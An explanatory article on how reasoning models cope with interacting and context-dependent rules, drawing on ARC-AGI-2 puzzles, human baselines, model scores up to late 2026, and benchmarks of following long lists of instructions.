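# How reasoning models handle tasks with simultaneous and context-switching rules

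## What are simultaneous and context-switching rules?

Simultaneous rules are two or more rules that a solver must apply to the same input, and they may interact. In Sudoku, for example, every digit has to fit its row, column and box at once. With context-switching rules, the correct rule depends on the situation, as when a driver keeps left in Britain and right in France. AI researchers build tests from both kinds of rules because people tend to pass such tests without practice, while AI systems have often failed them.

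The best-known example is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, while the best AI system scored 3% in May 2025. Later models have scored much higher, but it is less clear whether they did so by learning to combine rules or by practising on similar puzzles.

### Language models, reasoning and search

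A *language model* is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it, and writes by predicting repeatedly. During training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its processing units, to reduce its errors. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can learn about an unfamiliar puzzle only from the text it is processing.

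A *reasoning model* is a language model given further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a computer can check the answer.

The intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a forced explanation for every clue. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and, after a rather muddled last step, settled on the coffee bean. The riddle is a small problem of simultaneous constraints, since few answers fit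 all the clues, though several wrong ones fit one of them.

*Test-time search* means generating and checking many candidate solutions while solving one task. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes between using extra computation to lengthen a single chain of thought and using it to sample several and select the best. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) likewise treats chain of thought and external search algorithms as two ways to reach the same goal. Generating more candidates helps only if the check can tell right ones from wrong ones.

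### What an ARC task looks like

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. An *ARC task* has a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five, each with an input grid and its output grid. The solver must infer the unstated rule that turns inputs into outputs, then draw the complete output for a new test input (some tasks have more than one). Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver needs to count, recognise symmetry and connection, and treat a patch of cells as an object, but does not need language or facts about the world.

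ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but makes each puzzle more complex. Many tasks in the first version required a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". In one of the newer puzzles, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each position depends on the previous one, so the solver must work out every earlier position to find the last.

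### Telling the tasks apart

*Rule induction* is working out a rule from examples or feedback, and *rule application* is carrying out a rule already known. An ARC task requires both, so a wrong answer alone does not show where the solver went wrong. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, vary whether the solver is given the rules or must infer them, while keeping the puzzles the same. The puzzles are 6 × 6 relatives of Sudoku in which every row and column contains each of six symbols once and two to four further rules apply. One such rule sets each cell of row 6 to three more than the cell of row 1 in the same column, wrapping from 6 back to 1. A small neural network receives a coded description of the extra rules, two solved grids from which to infer them, or neither. On new puzzles under familiar sets of rules, it completed 99.2% of grids with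 the description, 95.2% with the solved grids, and 60.5% with neither.

Rules are simultaneous when they all apply to the same input, and context-switching when a feature of the input determines which rule applies. The crop-rescale-and-fit puzzle has simultaneous rules. A solver may carry them out in some order, but getting any of them wrong spoils the output. Another puzzle has context-switching rules. The solver stacks shapes at the left or the right of the grid depending on the colour of their outlines, so "stack left" and "stack right" never apply to the same shape. Chollet and colleagues state that current systems might find the stacking operation and still have great difficulty with the condition that governs it, but they give no measurement for this kind of task.

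Rules that change differ in how the solver learns of the change. If a visible cue in the input decides which rule applies, as the outline colour does, the rule is a *contextual rule*. One can always rewrite a contextual rule as a single longer rule with an "if" in it, and the same input always has the same correct output. An announcement ("from now on, sort by shape") works in much the same way as long as the solver keeps track of it. With a *hidden rule change*, identical inputs have different correct outputs before and after the change, so the solver can tell which rule is in force only from feedback on earlier answers. Psychologists have long used card-sorting tests of this kind, and they call it *perseveration* when someone carries on with the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong.

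| Task | Source of the rule | Relation between rules | Signal of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku variant with its rules written out | stated | all hold at once | no change |
| Sudoku variant with two solved grids | induced from examples | all hold at once | no change |
| ARC-AGI-2: crop, rescale and fit | induced from examples | all hold at once | no change |
| ARC-AGI-2: stack left or right by outline colour | induced from examples | one replaces another | visible cue |
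| Instructions that a user revises mid-conversation | stated | one replaces another | announcement |
| Card sorting with a silent switch | induced from feedback | one replaces another | none except feedback |

Some puzzles also use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out on the spot. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key to the colours of shapes elsewhere in the grid. A shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes as it does.

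### An invented example

The task below is an illustration and comes from no benchmark. It borrows the outline cue and the counting of holes from the real puzzles just described. Each grid contains two shapes with grey bodies, one outlined in red and one in blue. Red-outlined shapes move to the left edge and blue-outlined shapes to the right edge. At the same time the grey body of every shape turns green if it has one hole and yellow if it has two. The solver sees only the grids, which amount to this:

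| Grid | Outline | Size in cells | Holes | Moves | New body colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red | 7 × 5 | 1 | left | green |
| | blue | 5 × 3 | 2 | right | yellow |
| Demonstration 2 | red | 6 × 5 | 2 | left | yellow |
| | blue | 5 × 4 | 1 | right | green |
| Demonstration 3 | red | 7 × 6 | 2 | left | yellow |
| | blue | 5 × 3 | 2 | right | yellow |
| Test input | red | 5 × 3 | 2 | ? | ? |
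| | blue | 7 × 5 | 1 | ? | ? |

In all three demonstrations, the red-outlined shape is also the larger one, so a solver that infers "the largest shape goes left" reproduces every demonstration exactly. In the test input, the red-outlined shape is the smaller one. The correct output has the red-outlined shape on the left with a yellow body and the blue-outlined shape on the right with a green body. A solver using the size rule colours both shapes correctly but swaps their positions. ARC scoring gives no credit for a partly correct grid, so the solver fails the task despite having found one of its two rules.

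The solver applied two rules together correctly, but one of them was the wrong rule. Test-time search would not have caught the error if it checked only whether a candidate reproduces the demonstrations, because the size rule does. A longer search finds other rules that also pass, such as "any shape of 30 cells or more goes left". To choose among them, the solver needs some preference that the demonstrations do not supply. A person might sensibly guess that the puzzle's author probably had a reason for drawing outlines in two colours, though this can't be deduced from the grids.

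The same ambiguity can make a solver look better than it is. If the red-outlined shape had also been the larger one in the test input, the size rule would have produced a perfect answer, and the task would have been scored as solved. The human testing behind ARC-AGI-2 only partly guards against this. If two people solve a task, its demonstrations are enough for people with ordinary habits of perception, but more than one rule may still fit those demonstrations.

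### Kinds of generalisation

*Generalisation* is a system's performance on tasks that differ from those in its training. Tasks can differ in several ways, and a system may handle one kind of difference but fail at another.

The mildest novelty is a new instance of a known rule, such as applying the familiar rule about outlines to new shapes. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing language models, includes a version of this in which the known method stays the same but the problem gets larger.

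*Compositional generalisation* means combining known rules or concepts in ways not seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) sets a strict criterion for testing it: the training data must contain every basic element and every way of combining elements, but none of the types of combination in the test. For example, a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" has to handle "jump twice and turn left".

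Rules can be combined in different ways, however. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies a sequence of operations to strings of letters. One operation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and another shifts the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. A model can finish one operation before it starts the next. *OMEGA* is stricter and excludes problems that a model could solve by using its skills one after the other. Simultaneous constraints, as in Sudoku, are stricter still, because a digit that fits its row may have to be changed to fit its column. Good results on chained operations are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle rules that interact.

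Finally there are new rules. Very few are new in every part, and how the parts appeared in training turns out to matter a great deal. Gangloff and Hůla tested their network on worlds (their word for a grid with a fixed set of rules) that differed from the training worlds by graded steps. The figures are the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct:

| What is new in the test | With description | With two solved grids | No rule information |
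|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle only | 99.2 | 95.2 | 60.5 |
| The combination of rules | 98.5 | 95.4 | 65.4 |
| A pairing of rules kept apart throughout training | 67.6 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| A rule, all of whose components occurred together in pairs | 79.0 | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| A rule, some of whose components never occurred together | 34.6 | 65.0 | 52.1 |

The network handled new combinations of rules with almost no loss of accuracy unless training had withheld particular pairings of those rules, in which case accuracy fell sharply. More surprisingly, in the last row the network did worse with a correct description of the rules than with none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always receives a description never has to infer rules from the grid, so it cannot do so when the description contains an unfamiliar pairing. Their check supports this, since blanking out the description for half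 of the training samples raised that row's accuracy with a description from 34.6% to 58.8%.

The network in this experiment has about a million weights and writes no chain of thought, and its designers say they have not tested whether the results carry over to language models. The phrase "unseen combination" still calls for caution with language models, because it covers both the second and third rows of the table, which differ by about 31 points for a network working from descriptions.

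### Chollet's definition of intelligence

If the difficulty of a test depends so heavily on what came before it, we can't learn much about a system from its score alone. Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. As reproduced by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, the definition is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the system's priors (what it has built in), its experience, and the difficulty of the generalisation required. Chollet deliberately left skill itself out of the measure, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill a test requires. Suppose two systems solve the outline puzzle, one after practising on a million puzzles with outlines and the other from only the three demonstrations. They get the same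 score, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

One objection is that tying the definition to a benchmark makes it too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the result may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Gangloff and Hůla add that ARC puzzles rely on human visual conventions, such as reading connected cells as a single object, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those conventions. Both objections concern the choice of puzzles, and could be met by keeping the definition and testing efficiency on other material. A problem that is harder to resolve is that the definition requires an account of the system's experience. Outsiders lack this for most leading models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data.

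## How did frontier models do on ARC-AGI-2, and how has that changed?

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 because they doubted that scores on the first version (now called ARC-AGI-1) reliably measured reasoning. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of combinations of grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. Nearly half of the test could therefore be solved largely with computing power. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in every competition and had given contestants roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks.

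Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 were still only about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. By then, ARC-AGI-1 was nearing the end of its usefulness as a benchmark.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues removed every task that any entry had solved in 2020. They also compared the remaining tasks by eye and removed one of any two that a single program could probably solve. They ended up with three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the *public* set. ARC Prize doesn't publish the *semi-private* set, but official testing of commercial models sends its puzzles to the companies' servers. The *private* set is used only for competition entries, which run without an internet connection.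 A solver gets two attempts at each test grid and needs only one to be right.

### Four example puzzles

Chollet and colleagues wanted more of the tasks to require combining several ideas, and they illustrate this with four puzzles.

The ARC-AGI-2 paper uses puzzle 898e7135, which involves cropping, rescaling and fitting objects into holes, as its example of simultaneous rules that interact. Before rescaling, an object and its hole have the same shape but different sizes, so a solver that looks for an exact match finds nothing.

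Task cbebaa4b may have only one rule, but the solver has to apply it many times without a mistake because each placement depends on the one before. A solver that gets each placement right 90% of the time would complete a chain of ten only 35% of the time.

The contextual rule is in b5ca7ac4, the puzzle of stacking by outline colour. Chollet and colleagues compare it to control flow in a computer program, where "if" statements determine which instruction runs. The stacking operation is easier to find because every demonstration shows it. The solver must then notice that the side varies and look for what predicts it.

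Finally, in puzzle e3721c99, rectangles with holes serve as a colour key. The rule is short, but the solver has to treat the rectangles as symbols.

These demands are quite different. A model could fail the second puzzle through a careless error and the fourth because it never considers a key, but a single benchmark score combines both failures.

### How people did

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people attempted candidate puzzles on computers in a San Diego conference room. Chollet and colleagues paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, each consisting of a test input and its correct output. About a third of the tasks had more than one test pair. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background showed no clear relation to success.

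ARC Prize and others have published several figures for human performance, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | An "average human score", given without the set of tasks or the method of averaging |
| 62% | The share of all 13,405 attempts that succeeded, including attempts at puzzles later rejected |
| 66% | The share of attempts at test pairs that succeeded, apparently counting only puzzles that passed selection |
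| 75% | The average success rate per task, with every task counting equally |
| 100% | The share of final tasks that at least two people solved |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the 60% figure in its description of the benchmark, and ARC Prize gives it on its website. The 66% and 75% figures probably differ because one averages over attempts and the other over tasks. If two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten try another and five solve it, the average per task is 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, which is 58%.

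The 100% human score is the figure most likely to mislead, because it describes a panel in which different people solved different puzzles, whereas a model's score comes from one system attempting all 120. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an essay on an internet forum, points out that no individual is known to have solved the whole semi-private set. It also questions the selection rule, under which a puzzle was included if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. Some very hard puzzles must therefore have qualified by luck. Even if only one person in nine can solve a given puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

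The essay then estimates the average person's score on the semi-private set, which is the figure to compare with a model's score. About 4.8 people on average solved each of these tasks, and ARC Prize had said that 9 or 10 people attempted each one, so the essay puts average human performance at 53% or lower. This estimate is probably too low. There were 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, or about 7.3 per pair, and 4.8 successes out of 7.3 would be 66%. The "9 or 10" seems to come from dividing the same 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 tasks in the study, which counts a person twice for trying both test grids of one task.

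A fair estimate for the average participant is therefore between 50% and 66%. Participants were paid per solved puzzle and had a fixed 90 minutes, which gave them a reason to hurry and skip the difficult ones. The study also counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt. People who persisted with every puzzle would presumably have scored higher.

### The scores of May 2025

When Chollet and colleagues ran the leading systems on the semi-private sets of both benchmarks, the results as of 14 May 2025 were these:

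| System | Developer or origin | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects | 2024 competition winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium) | OpenAI | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | OpenAI | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro (low) | OpenAI | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | Anthropic | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber | 2020 competition winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |

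The words in brackets after the models' names are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

The systems' scores differ widely on ARC-AGI-1 but hardly at all on ARC-AGI-2. A score of 3.0% on 120 tasks amounts to three or four puzzles, and 0.9% to about one. Chollet and colleagues warn that scores below 5% mean little, since a system can get a few puzzles right through an incidental pattern or a crude rule of thumb. Icecuber, a brute-force search program from 2020, scored higher than two of the reasoning models, which supports the warning. The table therefore shows that every system failed, but it can't be used to rank them or identify their strengths.

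### From 3% to 95%

Scores stayed low for a few months and then rose very quickly. OpenAI reported 17.6% for GPT-5.1, according to a compilation by IntuitionLabs. In December 2025 two systems passed 50%. ARC Prize reported 54% for a search system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. In February 2026 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached about 85%, which the forum essayist who wrote about human baselines had not thought possible.

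The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of model scores on each version of the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September. The highest score in the table is 95.8%, for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, a difference from Astra of one puzzle on a set of 120.

ARC Prize verifies a score by testing the model on the semi-private set, whereas a developer can choose its own conditions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, gives its score as 95.0%, the maximum at any level of effort, and says that OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its public interface. Picking the best of several runs tends to raise a score a little, but ARC Prize lists the same 95.0%. OpenAI's and ARC Prize's figures also match for GPT-5.6 and three Claude models. OpenAI may have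 copied some of these figures from ARC Prize, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gives no ARC-AGI-2 result for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting because the connection to the model kept timing out. ARC Prize left the score out, although its general rule, given in *Leaderboard*, is to mark unfinished tasks as wrong.

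ARC Prize reports cost beside accuracy because, with unlimited money, a brute-force search could eventually solve any of these puzzles. The published costs per task on ARC-AGI-2 include the following:

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (medium) | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 72.1% | $2.74 |
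| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (low) | 46.0% | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (maximum) | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The last model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 per task in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. In late 2024, the o3 preview scored 88% on that benchmark at an estimated $20,000 per task, so the price of roughly the same score fell by a factor of a million in under two years.

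The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, matching earlier top scores at slightly higher cost. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto describes the cost of GPT-5.6's result as negligible.

These prices cover the computation used to solve the puzzles but not the cost of training, including any training to prepare a model for this kind of puzzle. A low price per task therefore shows that a model is cheap to run, but not that it learned the skill efficiently, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

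Human costs are hard to compare for a similar reason. The session fees in San Diego came to $7–$9 per test pair solved, excluding the $5 bonuses, but most of that money was for attending.

### The offline competition

Results from the public competition differ sharply from those of frontier models. The competition, ARC Prize 2025, ran from March to November 2025 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, records 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC won with 24.0% on the private set, at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize lists the ARChitects second with 16.5% and MindsAI third with 12.6%, while the teams in fourth and fifth place scored below 7%. No team came near the 85% needed for the $700,000 grand prize.

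The contest rules explain much of the gap between the entries and the commercial models. An entry has to solve 240 tasks in twelve hours on four graphics processors, with no internet access, so it can't use a large commercial model. ARC Prize puts the computing allowance at $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 each.

Yet money per task cannot be the main constraint, since DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% for a fifth of what NVARC spent. The larger difference is probably prior training. Commercial models have already been through enormous training runs, while entrants have to fit everything onto four processors. The competition also has stricter security, since its private tasks never reach a company's servers. A leading commercial model's score on the private set would therefore be useful, but the rules against internet access prevent this.

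The competition returned in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the track has $700,000 in prizes, including a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their entry, AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations. They report that it solved 13.3% of the public set on its own, at $0.000035 per task, and reached 31.5% on the Kaggle leaderboard when combined with NVARC's system from the year before.

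That leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, but the private set decides the prizes, so the final figure may well be lower. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC at 27.6%, apparently its leaderboard score, but NVARC won with 24.0%. Even 31.5% is only a third of what the best commercial models score.

### Were interacting rules the problem?

ARC Prize offered an explanation for the failures of 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that reasoning models could consistently find and apply the rule when a task had only one or very few global rules, which apply in the same way across the whole grid. The models struggled when several rules applied at once, especially if the rules interacted. They also struggled when context determined how a rule applied, and tended to fixate on superficial patterns. On puzzles with symbols, they checked for symmetry and mirroring and noticed which elements were connected, but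 did not work out that the symbols stood for anything.

This may be right, and it comes from people who had watched many models attempt the puzzles, but the published evidence is thin. Neither the technical report nor ARC Prize's results pages break down accuracy by type of rule. In May 2025 such a breakdown would have shown little anyway. If 30 of the 120 tasks had contextual rules, for instance, solving one of them instead of none would have raised a model's score on those tasks from zero to 3.3%.

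The distinction between the types is not very firm. The technical report uses cbebaa4b as its example of one rule applied over many steps and 898e7135 as its example of simultaneous rules, but ARC Prize's web announcement uses cbebaa4b to illustrate simultaneous rules. A puzzle can have both features, so anyone counting failures by type would first have to decide how to classify such puzzles.

The claim that models "consistently" handled single rules is also hard to reconcile with the scores. Chollet and colleagues say that a single high-level transformation is enough to solve most ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If so, o3 (medium) failed 47% of a benchmark consisting mostly of such tasks, and o3-mini failed about two-thirds of it.

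ARC-AGI-2 differs from ARC-AGI-1 in more than rule interaction. The newer puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts per task. The designers also removed tasks that brute force could solve and tried to avoid patterns that might appear elsewhere. People took an average of 2.7 minutes on the new puzzles, whereas they could solve many of the old ones almost instantly. Any of these design changes could lower a model's score. To isolate the effect of rule interaction, one would have to keep the grids and objects the same and vary only how the rules combine.

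A rough calculation shows how little we can conclude from the overall scores. Suppose each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were just four unrelated ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the solver had to get all four right. A model that scores *p* on ARC-AGI-1 would then score *p*⁴ on ARC-AGI-2. The next table compares this prediction with the published scores.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 (*p*⁴) | Actual ARC-AGI-2 |
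|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium), 2025 | 53.0% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 2026 | 53.5% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0, 2026 | 74.0% | 30.0% | 23.5% |
| Inkling, 2026 | 79.5% | 39.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | 89.0% | 62.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 98.5% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Of the models that ARC Prize lists from June to November 2026 with scores on both benchmarks, only two miss the prediction by more than ten points. Kimi K3 falls 19 points short and Qwen3.8-27B falls 16. The only justification for the number four is that it fits, and real puzzles vary too much in difficulty for the assumption to be strictly true. But the calculation gives roughly the right scores without including any special difficulty with interacting or contextual rules. Much of the drop from 53% to 3%, which looked like the loss of a whole ability,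 could have come from ordinary errors accumulating over longer puzzles.

The first two rows slightly support ARC Prize's position. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and o3 (medium) did almost equally well on ARC-AGI-1, but the newer model solved about three times as much of ARC-AGI-2. Something beyond general skill at grid puzzles may have improved in the year between them, perhaps the handling of combined rules or familiarity with the new format. The difference is only eight or nine puzzles, though.

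### The puzzles that models still fail

GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%, which means it misses about five of the 120 semi-private tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether these are the tasks with the most interacting rules, because the puzzles are withheld and the published scores don't show which tasks the model missed.

The public set offers a partial workaround. ARC Prize shows which of the 120 public tasks DeepSeek V4 Flash passed at each of three effort levels. Someone could label those tasks by type of rule and count the failures for each type. They would need results from many runs, because single results are unreliable. For example, the model solved tasks 0934a4d8, 142ca369 and 271d71e2 at the middle effort level but failed all three at the lower and higher levels.

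Some of the remaining failures may be due to ambiguous puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that people did poorly partly because some tasks have two or three equally good answers, and notes that ARC Prize acknowledged some deliberate ambiguity in its launch announcement. If such tasks were common, even a perfect solver would score well below 100%, and the essay predicted that no system would ever score above 95%.

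GPT-6.2 has now done so, which limits how common the problem can be. A careful solver loses no points on a task with two equally good answers, because it can submit both. With three good answers, two attempts succeed two-thirds of the time. Even if all of GPT-6.2's misses came from three-way ambiguity, only about one task in eight would be ambiguous in this way. This estimate assumes that the model chooses among the good answers at random. If it had learned the habits of ARC's puzzle-writers, it could guess which answer they intended, and the estimate could then be too low.

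## Can models apply many rules at once when the rules are written down?

When a model fails an ARC task, it may not have found the rule. If the prompt states the rules, the model's mistakes must come from misreading or misapplying them.

Even a model that has no trouble combining rules will often break at least one rule in a long list. If it follows each of *m* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p*ᵐ. At *p* = 0.98, that is 82% for 10 rules and 36% for 50. To follow all of 100 rules in 90% of its answers, a model could break each rule only about once in 950 answers.

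A steeper fall than this suggests that the rules interfere with one another, but the comparison can mislead when some rules are harder than others. Suppose a model always obeys nine rules and obeys a tenth 62% of the time, so it obeys all ten in 62% of its answers. A reader who knew only its average rate per rule, 96.2%, would expect 68% (0.962¹⁰) and wrongly conclude that the rules interfere.

### Rules that shape the same text

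*Instruction Capacity* (2026), by the independent researcher Kutomanov, reviews many earlier experiments on long lists of instructions. In one of them, Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions about the form of an answer, such as length limits or rules about capital letters. On average, GPT-4o followed an instruction 94% of the time when given it alone and 85% of the time when given ten at once. It followed all ten in 21% of its answers.

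A 94% success rate on single instructions predicts that all ten will be followed in 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of answers. The actual rate was about 20%, almost exactly the 0.85¹⁰ predicted by the 85% success rate per instruction when ten were given together. Failures within an answer were therefore roughly independent, and the extra loss came from each instruction being harder to follow alongside others.

This may happen because the model loses track of some instructions, or because the instructions interfere with each other. Harada and colleagues combined only compatible instructions, but even these apply to the same text, so each one leaves fewer answers that satisfy the rest. The clearest example of interference in Kutomanov's review is a rule that no line of code may exceed 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99% when it was the only rule, but these rates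 fell to 2% and 20% when five other style rules were added. Five more rules are not many to keep track of, so most likely some of them made the lines longer.

Rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. Mittal found that adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

Scores also depend on how answers are checked. In Harada and colleagues' test, 21.3% of answers followed all ten instructions when checked by a program, compared with 65.7% when judged by a language model. Scores from tests that rely on such judges may be far too high.

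IFScale, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, goes up to 500 instructions. Each one names a word that a business report must include. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. If every word had its own fixed chance of appearing, that share would stay level as the list grew. Instead it fell for every type of model, though in different ways:

- OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then got worse quickly and became erratic.
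- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate.
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout followed an exponential decline.

Most of the errors were omissions. When the list had 150 to 200 words, models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones, but on the longest lists the errors were spread evenly.

The same o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where a puzzle has only a handful of rules, so the number of simultaneous rules can't explain its failure there. IFScale's rules are trivial, though, because each only requires including a word, and a model can add the words one at a time. IFScale also doesn't measure memory alone, because the report has to be coherent. The test rejects a plain list of the words, even though it would satisfy every instruction. As Kutomanov points out, fitting 500 business terms into a sensible report is harder than fitting in ten, so the fall in scores reflects both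 the model's limits and the difficulty of the task.

Some dramatic-looking results are close to what the baseline predicts. Eliav tested five models with up to 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in under 2% of its answers. AgentIF is a test built from the instructions of real AI agents. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions, which contain 11.9 constraints on average. A model that meets each constraint about 90% of the time would score about 30%.

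### Rules that have nothing to do with each other

Kutomanov designed his own experiment so that the rules could not interfere with each other. Each rule replaces every occurrence of one noun with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a meaningless stream of nouns. No replacement word is itself a word to replace, so the rules never form a chain. He ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 2,958 of these tasks, with 1 to 256 rules and 20 to 10,240 words. A program checked all 642,430 replacements.

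Accuracy fell modestly as the number of rules grew. With everything else held constant, each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, so a rule applied correctly 95% of the time would drop to about 92.5%. Models also applied rules near the end of a long list less reliably, and the odds for rules 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule. Since the baseline predicts no change, even unrelated rules seem to interfere a little.

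The density of replacements had a much larger effect. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text consisted of only eight different nouns, so that every word needed replacing. It got almost all of them right when the text had 64 different nouns, even though that text was longer.

In a third of the tasks, the model lost its place in the text. It skipped lines, merged them or stopped before the end, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. The odds of this rose about elevenfold with each doubling of the text, but the number of rules had no effect once length and density were the same. Kutomanov suggests, but hasn't tested, that the model keeps its place by matching the last few words it wrote against the original, which gets harder when most of those words are replacements. These errors come in clusters, so they break the baseline's assumption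 that each rule fails separately.

Kutomanov's headline figure is an "instruction capacity" of about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, falling to 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. To calculate it, he adds up a penalty for every rule on the list and finds the length at which the total equals the gap between the model's accuracy under ideal conditions and 95%. He states that this isn't the length at which a single replacement succeeds 95% of the time. By his own fitted equations, the last rule on a list of 37 would succeed more than 99.9% of the time under those ideal conditions. The capacity could still be a fair way to compare models, but he has measured it for only one.

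### Rules the model has to look up

Kutomanov's lists contain only rules that apply to the text. Most rules in laws and company handbooks don't apply to a given case, so a reader has to find the relevant ones first.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 4.94 million invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest" and a rule that anything entering a forest catches fire. Common sense doesn't help with these. Some questions need a single rule, some need up to eight rules for separate sub-questions, and others need a chain of up to four steps, in which each conclusion becomes the premise of the next. For example, a model would have to chain the two rules above to conclude that a happy X will catch fire.

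Yu and colleagues report that existing models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, have substantial difficulty when the pool of rules is large. Their method, DynaRule, inserts the rules into the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much earlier material influences the next word, and trains the model to look up rules again at each step of its reasoning. With 10,000 rules in the pool, DynaRule ranked a correct rule first more than 85% of the time, over 60 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative. Average accuracy on the questions rose by up to 19 percentage points.

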